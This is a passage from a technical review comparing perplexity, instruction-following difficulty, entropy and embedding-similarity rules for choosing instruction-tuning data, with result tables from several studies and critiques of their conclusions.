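1. For each instruction, collect several responses from existing datasets or from different models.
2. Compute the probability of each response, given the instruction, under the base model that is about to be trained.
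3. Keep the most probable response and train on it as usual.

Step 2 uses the probability of the whole response, which favours short responses unless the software averages it over the tokens.

The clearest test used data from two open projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The researchers found 350,400 instructions with at least two different responses, and trained each base model on the most probable response to each instruction, a random one or the least probable one. The table gives the average of six scores, two from AlpacaEval and the rest from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The paper's own table labels the least probable responses "Highest", presumably meaning highest perplexity.

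| Base model | Most probable | Random | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

The order is the same for all three models, and each comparison uses the same instructions and the same number of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher when trained on the selected responses than when trained on all 1.03 million responses to these instructions, which gave an average score of 34.2.

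An earlier experiment in the paper used about 80,800 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, with extra solutions from six models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 when trained on the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability, and 38.8 when trained only on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six. The gap was much wider for Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 56.7 and 42.9 in the same comparison.

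In both experiments, the researchers had already screened the candidates for quality. In the first, they checked the new solutions' answers, and in the second, they took only the preferred responses from the comparison data. GRAPE's results therefore support choosing the most probable of several good responses, but they do not show that probability can be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

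Familiar responses may help because they change the model less, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that they help. If the explanation is correct, the weights should move less during training on familiar responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved only slightly less, a distance of 8.196 with the most probable responses and 8.202 with the least probable.

Favoring likely responses can also hurt performance when taken to an extreme. Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of each base model, used it to generate solutions, and then trained a fresh copy on those solutions. The solutions should be likely under the base model, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 29.4 after training on them, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

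Preferring likely responses doesn't settle which instructions to keep. Suppose a pool contains an easy instruction whose two responses have perplexities of 1.3 and 1.6, and a hard one whose responses have perplexities of 3 and 5. A selector that keeps the two lowest scores takes both responses to the easy instruction and drops the hard one. A selector that keeps the two highest does the reverse. GRAPE takes the most likely response to each instruction, here those at 1.3 and 3, so it keeps both instructions. Comparing responses to the same instruction also holds the task's subject and difficulty fixed, whereas in a ranking of the whole pool they affect the scores along with the qualities of the response. A developer could, without contradiction, prefer hard instructions and the most likely good response to each.

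### The rules side by side

Su and colleagues compared the rules on the more usual task of selecting pairs from a pool. They used four pools of 10,000 examples and kept 10% of each, or 20% for code. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the mathematics examples and Llama 3 8B on the others, and computed perplexities with the base model being trained. For IFD and Superfiltering, they followed the original implementations. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column. Judge models scored the responses to general instructions, and the other columns come from tests with right and wrong answers.

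| Training data | Mathematics | General instructions | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 27.04 | 5.66 | 49.81 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.65 | 4.88 | 42.43 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.83 | 5.63 | 50.50 | 39.7 |
| Random | 25.80 | 3.81 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| IFD | 21.99 | 6.52 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| Superfiltering | 25.31 | 7.35 | 38.29 | 39.4 |
| All 10,000 examples | 27.05 | 4.93 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
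| None (base model) | 12.61 | 0.81 | 47.87 | 39.6 |

Lowest perplexity is the safest of the three perplexity rules. It beats random selection in three of the four subjects and trails by half a point in the fourth. Highest perplexity does about as well as lowest on general instructions and slightly better on medicine, but it scores 4.2 points lower in mathematics. In medicine the middle band does far worse than either end, which counts against the idea that the middle avoids the faults of both. Su and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so the gaps of about a point, including all those between the perplexity rules and random selection on code, could be due to chance.

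The two IFD methods vary even more. Superfiltering scores nearly twice as high as random selection on general instructions, but in medicine it scores almost ten points lower than the untrained model. IFD does worse than random selection in every subject except general instructions, and on code it also does worse than the untrained model.

Length may explain part of this. Selecting the longest responses scored 6.98 on general instructions and 38.85 in medicine, both close to Superfiltering's scores. The two methods' scores were not close in mathematics, where selecting the longest responses scored only 18.78.

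Su and colleagues' own method compares the base model with a copy tuned briefly on a random tenth of the pool. They measure how the tuning changes the model's *entropy* on each response. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over all the tokens it could choose, so unlike surprisal it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. They discard the pairs whose loss changed most in either direction, then keep those with the lowest value of entropy before tuning minus entropy after it. The method scored 31.63 in mathematics, 7.47 on general instructions, 56.42 in medicine and 45.1 on code, higher than every row in the table.

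Whether to keep low-entropy or high-entropy data can depend strongly on the subject, as the paper's tests with the base model's simple entropy also show. In mathematics, keeping the lowest-entropy data scored 29.80 and keeping the highest scored 21.63. In medicine, keeping the lowest scored 37.74 and keeping the highest scored 57.03. The 57.03 is higher than the medicine score of the paper's own method, although the paper describes that method as the best in all four subjects.

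Superfiltering scored below random selection in a test on larger pools, which suggests that its success on general instructions is fragile. When Su and colleagues selected 10% of 52,000 general examples, random selection scored 7.20 and Superfiltering 6.61. With 10% of 100,000 mathematics examples, the scores were 27.94 and 27.51. Their own method still scored highest, with 8.01 on general instructions and 29.80 on mathematics. The test did not include the plain perplexity rules. On general instructions, increasing the random sample from 1,000 examples to about 5,200 nearly doubled its score, which left much less room for improvement through filtering.

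### Changing the rule with the budget

The best part of the ranking may depend on how much data a developer keeps, so Zhang and Gross propose a rule that changes with the budget. It keeps the easiest examples when the budget is a large share of the pool, moves to the middle of the ranking as the budget shrinks, and chooses at random within a wide middle band when the budget is very small. They reason that a large subset will resemble the full pool anyway, so the main benefit comes from removing the hardest and noisiest examples. In a small subset, every example needs to be informative, but a narrow slice of the ranking may contain many similar ones. Choosing at random from a wider band is meant to restore variety.

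They express the trade-off as a formula for the ideal distribution of scores in the subset:

Q(s) ∝ P(s) · exp(u(s) / λ)

Here P(s) is how common the score s is in the full pool, u(s) is how useful examples with that score are at the given budget, and λ sets how closely the subset should resemble the pool. A very large λ amounts to random selection, while a small λ concentrates the subset on the most useful scores. The formula works for any function u, so experiments have to determine which scores are useful. The large-budget experiments that Zhang and Gross describe involved training models to continue Wikipedia text, which is not instruction tuning.

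For mathematics, they also change the score. A worked solution may have a hundred tokens of reasoning and a final answer of one or two, so the answer barely affects perplexity over the whole response. They compute the average loss separately for the reasoning and the answer, standardize each by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and add them, giving the answer half the weight of the reasoning. At a budget of 10%, they take twice as many examples as they need from the middle of this ranking and pick half of them at random.

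The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved after training on 10% of the data. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MATH contains competition problems. The models are versions of Llama 3 that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Test and model size | PPL-Factory | Random | Middle perplexity | Highest perplexity | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1B | 36.32 | 35.94 | 34.95 | 31.92 | 39.88 |
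| GSM8K, 3B | 62.77 | 62.55 | 59.89 | 59.89 | 61.87 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 67.25 | 64.67 | 65.13 | 58.76 | 71.42 |
| MATH, 1B | 21.8 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| MATH, 3B | 32.0 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| MATH, 8B | 35.6 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.2 |

PPL-Factory beats random selection in every row, but by less than half a point in three of the six. The 8B model's lead on MATH is two problems out of 500. The paper also reports a second set of results for the 8B model on GSM8K with 10% of the data, where PPL-Factory scores 70.24 and random selection 65.67. This PPL-Factory score differs from the one in the table by three points, which is more than most of the gaps in the table.

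The fixed middle band does worse than random selection in four of the six rows, as does highest perplexity. The new approach also did little for plain response perplexity. When Zhang and Gross replaced their combined score with the loss of the whole response, the 1B model solved 35.25% of the GSM8K problems at a 10% budget, slightly fewer than with random selection. At a 30% budget, it solved 36.47% with the whole-response loss, 36.62% with random selection and 39.42% with the combined score. Splitting the response therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right part of the ranking, but it limits the method to data in which a program can separate the reasoning from the answer.

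### Whether another model can do the scoring

All of these rules depend on which model computes the score. *Superfiltering* argues that weak and strong models rank examples similarly by difficulty. On three datasets, the rank correlation between GPT-2's scores and Llama 2 7B's was between 0.73 and 0.76 for perplexity and between 0.68 and 0.80 for IFD. But rankings that are similar overall can still differ greatly at the top, which is the only part a selector uses. When each model picked the top 5% by IFD, the two selections shared only 24% to 42% of their pairs. This overlap is well above the 5% expected by chance, but most of the selected data still depended on the scoring model.

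Su and colleagues examined the same question for their own entropy score, not for perplexity or IFD. The 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 shared 62% to 64% of their selections. They describe this overlap as typical of models from the same family, but it comes from that one pair, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B shared only 37% to 46%. A Qwen and a Llama model shared 15% to 20%.

They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the mathematics examples that each model had chosen. It averaged 30.84 with data chosen by the 14B Qwen model and 27.93 with data it chose itself. With data chosen by the two Llama models, it averaged 26.31 and 25.74, about the same as the 25.80 for random selection. The 27.93 should be treated with some caution, because the same model reached 31.63 with its own choices in the main comparison. The selecting model's family mattered more than its size. Data chosen by a 0.5B Qwen model brought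 the 7B model to 28.4, a higher score than it reached with data from either of the much larger Llama models.

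## When does perplexity put the wrong examples first?

Perplexity measures how hard a response is to predict, but not why. A response can score high because it is wrong or low because it repeats itself, so poor training examples can appear at either end of the ranking.

### Errors that look difficult

Selecting for high IFD is the rule most vulnerable to errors. A correct program usually has a low IFD because seeing the task makes it much easier for the model to predict. If the program solves the wrong problem, the instruction helps less, so the IFD is closer to 1. Suppose two answers to the same question each have a perplexity of 6 without the question. With the question, the correct answer's perplexity falls to 2 and the wrong answer's only to 5.4. Their IFDs are 0.33 and 0.9, so the selector keeps the wrong answer.

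Li and colleagues compared high IFD, low response perplexity and random selection on two pools of 20,000 programming examples. One pool held human answers from StackExchange. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers in the other pool. A quarter of these were its own answers to StackExchange questions, a quarter were rewritten human answers, and the rest came from two methods of generating new tasks. They scored the examples with Llama 3 8B and tuned CodeLlama 7B. The tables show pass@1 in percent on two benchmarks, HumanEval for Python and MultiPL-E for the other languages.

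Human-written answers:

| Selection | Share kept | Python | Java | JavaScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 32.87 | 30.92 | 33.84 | 28.51 |
| Random | 50% | 29.79 | 30.14 | 32.86 | 28.48 |
| Random | 25% | 30.04 | 30.22 | 33.06 | 28.89 |
| Random | 12.5% | 27.94 | 27.53 | 31.48 | 25.29 |
| Lowest perplexity | 50% | 33.27 | 29.73 | 32.67 | 28.46 |
| Lowest perplexity | 25% | 32.29 | 29.33 | 32.45 | 28.73 |
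| Lowest perplexity | 12.5% | 27.40 | 28.67 | 31.30 | 26.36 |
| Highest IFD | 50% | 26.50 | 29.72 | 32.97 | 27.86 |
| Highest IFD | 25% | 24.12 | 29.29 | 32.50 | 26.89 |
| Highest IFD | 12.5% | 8.22 | 26.79 | 30.11 | 23.99 |

Machine-written answers:

| Selection | Share kept | Python | Java | JavaScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 40.63 | 32.67 | 36.89 | 32.68 |
| Random | 50% | 39.04 | 31.75 | 35.59 | 32.76 |
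| Random | 25% | 35.61 | 31.33 | 36.68 | 30.53 |
| Random | 12.5% | 34.99 | 31.34 | 35.91 | 31.08 |
| Lowest perplexity | 50% | 31.91 | 32.44 | 37.02 | 33.22 |
| Lowest perplexity | 25% | 35.55 | 31.85 | 35.40 | 31.28 |
| Lowest perplexity | 12.5% | 27.37 | 30.90 | 36.34 | 30.46 |
| Highest IFD | 50% | 38.93 | 31.80 | 35.03 | 32.22 |
| Highest IFD | 25% | 35.93 | 32.47 | 34.46 | 30.89 |
| Highest IFD | 12.5% | 34.35 | 30.34 | 32.97 | 30.46 |

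The worst result is 8.22% in Python, from tuning on the 2,500 human-written examples with the highest IFD. Tuning on a random 2,500 gave 27.94%. Untuned CodeLlama 7B scores 29.98% on a public leaderboard, so if the test conditions are comparable, tuning on the high-IFD examples made the model much worse. Li and colleagues observed that IFD may give high scores to erroneous examples in crowdsourced code of uneven quality. The results from the machine-written pool fit this explanation. GPT-4 rated the machine-written answers as more correct on average than the human-written ones (3.64 against 2.68), and selecting the machine-written examples with the highest IFD scored within a point of random selection in Python at every size.

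Errors alone don't obviously explain why the damage was so uneven. The same 2,500 examples lowered the model's score by almost 20 points in Python but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points in the other languages. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained on human preferences, without using perplexity, produced the same pattern, and its 2,500 examples gave 11.04% in Python and scores within a point of random selection elsewhere. The faulty answers may have been mostly in Python, or the selected answers may have taught the model a layout that the Python test handles badly, such as explanation mixed in with code. The high-IFD model still solved 25.58% of the Python problems when given ten attempts at each, so it had not lost the ability entirely. Length is an unlikely cause, because selecting the longest 12.5% of examples gave 28.12%.

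### Low perplexity on code

Selecting low-perplexity examples had mixed results on the human-written pool. In Python, it reached 33.27% with half the data, higher than random selection and slightly higher than using all the data, and it beat random selection by more than two points with a quarter of the data. In the other three languages, it was slightly below random selection at both sizes. But with 12.5% of the data, it was about a point above random selection in Java and C++ and slightly below it in Python.

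On the machine-written pool, the model trained on the 12.5% of examples with the lowest perplexity scored 27.37% in Python, compared with 34.99% for random selection. The gap was just as wide with half the data but almost disappeared with a quarter. This is odd because the lowest-perplexity half contains the lowest-perplexity quarter, so adding examples made the model worse. In Java, JavaScript and C++, the lowest-perplexity half beat random selection. Across both pools, low perplexity beat random selection in 10 of 24 comparisons, and high IFD did so in 5.

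Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of low perplexity to inconsistent style in the selected data. Other causes are possible:

- The machine-written answers were nearly all easy to predict, with a mean perplexity of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the lowest-ranked ones may be trivial programs that teach the model little.
- The ranking may have selected by source. On a smaller sample of StackExchange questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers had a mean perplexity of 1.78 and its rewritten ones 1.84. If those means hold for the whole pool, the other half must average about 1.53, and a low-perplexity filter would draw mostly from that half.
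- The selection may have been too narrow. Pandia and colleagues found that adding perplexity to a selector designed to cover the whole pool brought no noticeable gain and hurt at small budgets.
- Llama 3 8B may have been a poor judge of what CodeLlama 7B would find familiar.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the problem may not be specific to perplexity. Selecting 12.5% of the machine-written pool by GPT-3.5 Turbo's quality ratings gave 29.08% in Python, and selecting the same share with the preference ranker gave 29.20%. Both results were far below those of random selection.

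### Style that lowers perplexity

Repetitive or formulaic writing can lower perplexity without making a response more useful. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) encountered this problem in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* while comparing ways of generating answers to the same questions. Each strategy combined a teacher model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt, such as a request to work step by step. Choosing the most probable response had worked well for GRAPE in this setting.

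In one demonstration, a teacher model was asked to restate correct answers as repetitively as possible. Mistral 7B Instruct, the model to be trained, gave these responses a mean perplexity of 4.94 on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, compared with 5.55 for GPT-4o's direct answers. On PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, the figures were 4.55 and 6.28. Step-by-step answers had the lowest perplexity on both, at 4.48 and 4.29. Yet on some tasks, the model's own first answers were very unlikely to be either repetitive or step-by-step. A response in an unusual style can still have low perplexity because its few surprising tokens are averaged with the predictable ones that follow.

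Ren and colleagues argue that a response is familiar to a model if it resembles the answers the model would give. They write this as an average over the model's possible answers y:

F(ŷ) = Σ s(y, ŷ) p(y | x)

Here ŷ is the candidate response and s is its similarity in meaning to y. If s is 1 for identical responses and 0 for all others, F is the probability of ŷ. With a less strict measure of similarity, F also includes probability from paraphrases of ŷ, much as in the similarity-adjusted surprisal of Meister and colleagues.

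Self-aligned perplexity is a cheaper substitute for F. It uses the model's own writing as an example of style:

1. Take a small sample of questions, usually 50, and have the model answer each one.
2. Optionally, discard the answers that are wrong.
3. For each question, build a prompt that contains the question, the model's answer to a different question and an order to follow that answer's style.
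4. Compute the perplexity of each strategy's response after this prompt, average over the sample and choose the strategy with the lowest average.

The example comes from a different question so that the model picks up the style without copying the answer. When the prompt contained a direct answer by GPT-4o as the example, the perplexity of the redundant ECQA responses rose from 4.94 to 5.62, while that of the direct answers fell from 5.55 to 4.77. The redundant responses went from second place to last.

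The next table shows three cases from the paper, chosen to illustrate its method's advantage. Accuracy is the share of test questions the model answered correctly after training on each set of responses. API-Bank tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

| Model and task | Responses | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
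| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Claude, direct | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3, MATH | Step by step | 56.0% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3, MATH | Claude, direct | 49.5% | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5, API-Bank | Step by step | 41.0% | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2.5, API-Bank | Claude, direct | 46.1% | 3.14 | 2.90 |

In each case, ordinary perplexity is lower for the worse training set, and self-aligned perplexity is lower for the better one. The worse set consists of step-by-step responses only on API-Bank. On the two mathematics tasks it consists of direct answers, so a bias towards step-by-step writing can't fully explain why ordinary perplexity ranks the sets wrongly.

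Over 16 tasks and three models, choosing a strategy by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for using the best single strategy everywhere. The gain over the average strategy was larger on tasks where extra training data made more difference, reaching 3.5 points. On tasks where moving from 100 to 1,000 examples improved accuracy by more than 2%, the weighted rank correlation between self-aligned perplexity and the training results was only 0.42. Training a model on 100 examples from each strategy and testing it gave lower correlations, 0.22 or 0.36 depending on the training settings, and took far more computation.

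The method ranks whole strategies, and its rankings can be wrong when the sample is small. With Llama 3, one sample of ten questions gave a correlation of 0.39 and another gave 0.08. The method also offers little protection against errors. Ren and colleagues checked the teachers' answers against the correct ones and allowed up to three attempts, so most candidates were already correct.

### Tokens that the average hides

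IFD has its own problem with averaging, which *T-SHIRT* tries to fix by scoring only some of the tokens. For each response token, it computes how much the instruction changes the log-probability:

Δₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

IFD is the exponential of minus the average Δₜ, so tokens whose probability the instruction barely changes push it towards 1. For example, if a response has already mentioned a famous scientist and the name "Albert", a model can predict "Einstein" without seeing the instruction. When measured with GPT-2, about 22% of response tokens in the Alpaca-GPT-4 dataset are this uninformative, with Δₜ between −0.01 and 0.01.

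The selective version, S-IFD, ranks the tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of Δₜ, keeps the top 50% or 75%, and computes IFD from those tokens alone. The paper shows two Alpaca-GPT-4 pairs with nearly the same IFD but very different S-IFD scores. In the pair with the lower S-IFD, most of the tokens have a Δₜ close to zero.

For example, suppose the instruction raises the log-probability of ten tokens in a 100-token response by 1 each and has no effect on the other 90. The average Δₜ is 0.1, so IFD is 0.90. S-IFD is 0.37 if it keeps only the ten affected tokens. If Δₜ is instead 0.1 for all 100 tokens and S-IFD keeps them all, both scores are 0.90. S-IFD therefore removes the dilution from unaffected tokens, but it still ranks a pair higher when the instruction does less to predict the remaining tokens, whether or not those tokens are right.

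Small changes in wording can also move a pair up or down the ranking. When the researchers replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction to average four integers, both IFD and S-IFD fell sharply. They therefore add random noise to the token embeddings 30 times and recompute S-IFD each time. They select the pairs with the highest average scores, twice as many as they need, and keep the half whose scores vary least.

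The table compares models tuned on 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. Each result is an average over eight benchmarks, six graded against standard answers and two graded by a judge model.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| Longest responses | 46.82 | 56.88 |
| IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 |
| *T-SHIRT*, top 50% of tokens | 47.34 | 57.60 |
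| *T-SHIRT*, top 75% of tokens | 47.71 | 57.52 |

*T-SHIRT* outperforms IFD by 0.4 to 0.8 points, and outperforms selecting the longest responses by a similar margin. Its lead over random selection is much larger, but for Qwen2.5 7B most of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the model tuned on random data scored 33.13 and the top-50% version of *T-SHIRT* scored 86.81. Without GSM8K, the gap between their averages shrinks from 7.9 points to 1.4.

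Token selection accounts for only part of the gain over IFD. On the six benchmarks with standard answers, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.01 with IFD, 60.66 with token selection alone (S-IFD) and 60.84 with ordinary IFD plus the noise test. Using both gave 60.91, so the gains from the two changes largely overlap. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 69.21 on the same benchmarks with 10,000 pairs chosen by *T-SHIRT* from Magpie, a larger dataset, compared with 68.96 for IFD.

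### Choosing a teacher by perplexity

Developers could also use perplexity to decide which model should write the training responses. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had models from six families answer the same 100,000 instructions and tuned five small base models on each set of answers. They ranked the teachers by the tuned models' average win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a judge model. The strongest models were often not the best teachers. For example, answers from Gemma 2 9B produced better tuned models than answers from Gemma 2 27B for almost all the base models.

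They then checked which scores could have predicted the ranking without any tuning. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship. The reward model is a separate model trained to rate responses. CAR, the paper's own score, is the average reward divided by 1 + 3L, where L is the base model's average loss on the responses.

| Base model | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, base model | IFD, GPT-2 | IFD, base model | Reward model | CAR |
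|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that neither perplexity nor IFD predicts the best teacher well. Their conclusion holds for perplexity but understates how well IFD did, since its average of 0.84 is close to CAR's 0.89. Some of IFD's success may come from length, because long responses tend to have a high IFD and average response length alone had a correlation of 0.59. CAR barely improved on the reward model it contains, so the base model's loss added little to the reward model's measure of response quality.

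A later study of mathematical reasoning also found perplexity to be a weak guide. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models write long solutions to 5,000 problems and tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions. The solutions' average surprisal under the model about to be trained had a mean correlation, ignoring sign, of 0.49 with the tuned models' results. A quality score based on simple rules about word frequency did better, at 0.65.

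Solutions could make poor training data if their surprisal was either too low or too high. Qwen2.5 7B reached 47.6% accuracy after training on solutions by Magistral Small, which had an average surprisal of 0.55, and 52.0% with solutions by Qwen3 8B, which averaged 0.65. It reached only 42.7% with solutions by GPT-OSS 20B, which averaged 1.36, the highest among the six teachers that the paper uses as examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that highly predictable solutions contain too little that is new, while very surprising ones are too far from what the model can already do.

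The Rank-Surprisal Ratio is meant to separate useful novelty from a bad fit. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable at 1. The score is the sum of the response tokens' ranks, with each rank capped at 100, divided by their total surprisal. Lower scores are better. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.9 nats and contributes the same amount to perplexity whatever its rank, but its ratio is about 0.8 if it ranks third and about 5.1 if it ranks twentieth.

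This ratio had a mean correlation of 0.86 with the results. Yang and colleagues also used it to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem:

| Model being trained | Random | Lowest surprisal | Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

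Choosing the lowest surprisal is essentially GRAPE's rule. It beat random selection for four of the five models, but by less than 1.5 points in three of them, so GRAPE's larger gains may not carry over to long reasoning. The new ratio won by a wide margin for all five models. However, its correlation with the results falls from 0.86 to 0.70 if ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100. The experiments also cover mainly mathematics, and they compare solutions to the same problem, which is easier than ranking a pool of different problems.

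### How the scoring model changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues' comparison shows how much the scoring model can matter, because it keeps the responses and training results the same. Replacing GPT-2 with the base model raised the average correlation from 0.11 to 0.43 for perplexity, but only from 0.76 to 0.84 for IFD. IFD may depend less on the scoring model because it divides one perplexity by another, which cancels some of the extra perplexity GPT-2 assigns to any modern response. This would help explain why GPT-2 can work as a low-compute scorer for IFD but not for plain perplexity.

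GPT-2 also ranks the data the same way whichever model a developer plans to train, but the best data differs between models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was the second-best of the 11 teachers for Llama 3.1 8B but only the seventh-best for Qwen2.5 3B. Scoring the data with the model being trained addresses this, but it doesn't make surprisal reliable. Its correlation with results still ranged from 0.24 for Qwen3 14B to 0.70 for Qwen2.5 3B.

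Scoring models also rate individual tokens differently. *T-SHIRT* reports that about 28% of the Alpaca-GPT-4 response tokens were uninformative when scored with either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 22% when scored with GPT-2. Such differences can add up to different selections. Su and colleagues found that the examples selected by entropy with a Qwen model and with a Llama model overlapped by at most a fifth.

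The scoring model can also differ within a single study. Ivison and colleagues compute perplexity with the base model but IFD with a model they first train on representative samples, so their comparison changes both the score and the model used to compute it.

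## What does instruction-response similarity reward, and what does cosine miss?

A semantic-relatedness filter rewards responses that share the instruction's topic and vocabulary, so it is good at catching responses that belong to a different instruction. It is much worse at telling a right answer from a wrong one on the same topic, and it can rank a response that repeats the question above one that answers it.

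### How the filter works

The filter computes the cosine between the embeddings of each instruction and its response, then keeps the pairs with the highest scores. The encoder that Necula and colleagues use produces 384 coordinates, and they scale every vector to length 1. The lengths in the cosine formula then drop out, leaving only a sum of products:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₃₈₄v₃₈₄

Cosine similarity compares each coordinate of the instruction's embedding only with the same coordinate of the response's embedding. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform embeddings to make their axes easier to interpret, then read the cosine as the sum of the meaning that two texts share along each axis.

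Li and colleagues call the comparison linear in the sense that, for a fixed instruction vector, the score is a weighted sum of the response's coordinates, with the instruction's coordinates as the weights. Swapping the two texts leaves the score unchanged, so the formula treats a request and its answer alike. It also has no trainable parameters to describe how an answer should relate to a request.

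An invented example with two coordinates shows what cosine similarity can miss. Suppose the first coordinate reflects the topic, and the second is positive for questions and negative for answers. A question has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

| Text compared with the question | Vector | Cosine | Score if the second product is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the question | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
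| The answer | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| A question on another topic | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 |

Cosine ranks the paraphrase first and the answer last, below an unrelated question. Subtracting the second product instead of adding it puts the answer first. A comparison with adjustable weights could learn to subtract it, and Li and colleagues' ranker replaces cosine with a small neural network for a similar reason.

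### What the encoder can learn

One reply is that only the last step is linear. The encoder is a deep non-linear network, and training can teach it to give questions and their answers similar vectors. The second coordinate in the example above would then shrink or disappear.

Developers usually train such encoders by contrast. They take a text q, a matching text p⁺ and several texts p⁻ that do not match, and minimise

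−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ) ]

where sim is the cosine and the sum runs over the texts that do not match. The loss falls when the cosine with the match rises relative to the others. If the matches are answers to questions, a high cosine can come to mean more than a shared topic. But the encoder learns only the distinctions it needs for this task. When the other texts are answers to unrelated questions, recognising the topic is usually enough.

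Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the angle between learned vectors means anything. They study recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. Under one common training objective, a developer could multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10 without changing any prediction, but the cosines between items would change. For example, items at (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6. After the rescaling, they lie at (10, 2) and (10, −2) and have a cosine of 0.92.

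The proof covers only linear models, and even there a second common objective gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the vectors can't be freely rescaled if they must have length 1 during training, because rescaling would change their lengths. He says that sentence-transformers, the family that includes Necula and colleagues' encoder, train this way. If so, the arbitrariness is probably not a problem for this filter, although its score could still measure the wrong thing.

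A different limit comes from squeezing each text into one vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search engine over n documents in which any set of k documents might be the right result for some query. If the right documents must always beat the rest by a cosine gap of at least 2γ, the number of coordinates d has to satisfy

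d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. With a million documents, sets of 100 and a gap of 0.2, the bound is 425 coordinates, more than the 384 that Necula and colleagues' encoder has. But a filter for training data faces an easier problem, since it only has to match each instruction with its own response. With k = 1, the same formula asks for just six coordinates. The theorem is therefore not much of an argument against the filter.

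Weller and colleagues' experiments are more worrying. They wrote 46 short descriptions of what different people like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. Vectors with twelve coordinates are enough to rank both right answers in the top two for every query. Yet the best embedding model, which uses far more coordinates, put fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the descriptions and queries together, got every query right. An embedding model has to summarise each text without seeing the other. Response perplexity avoids this limitation because the scoring model reads the instruction before it predicts the response.

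### Repeated questions and one-word answers

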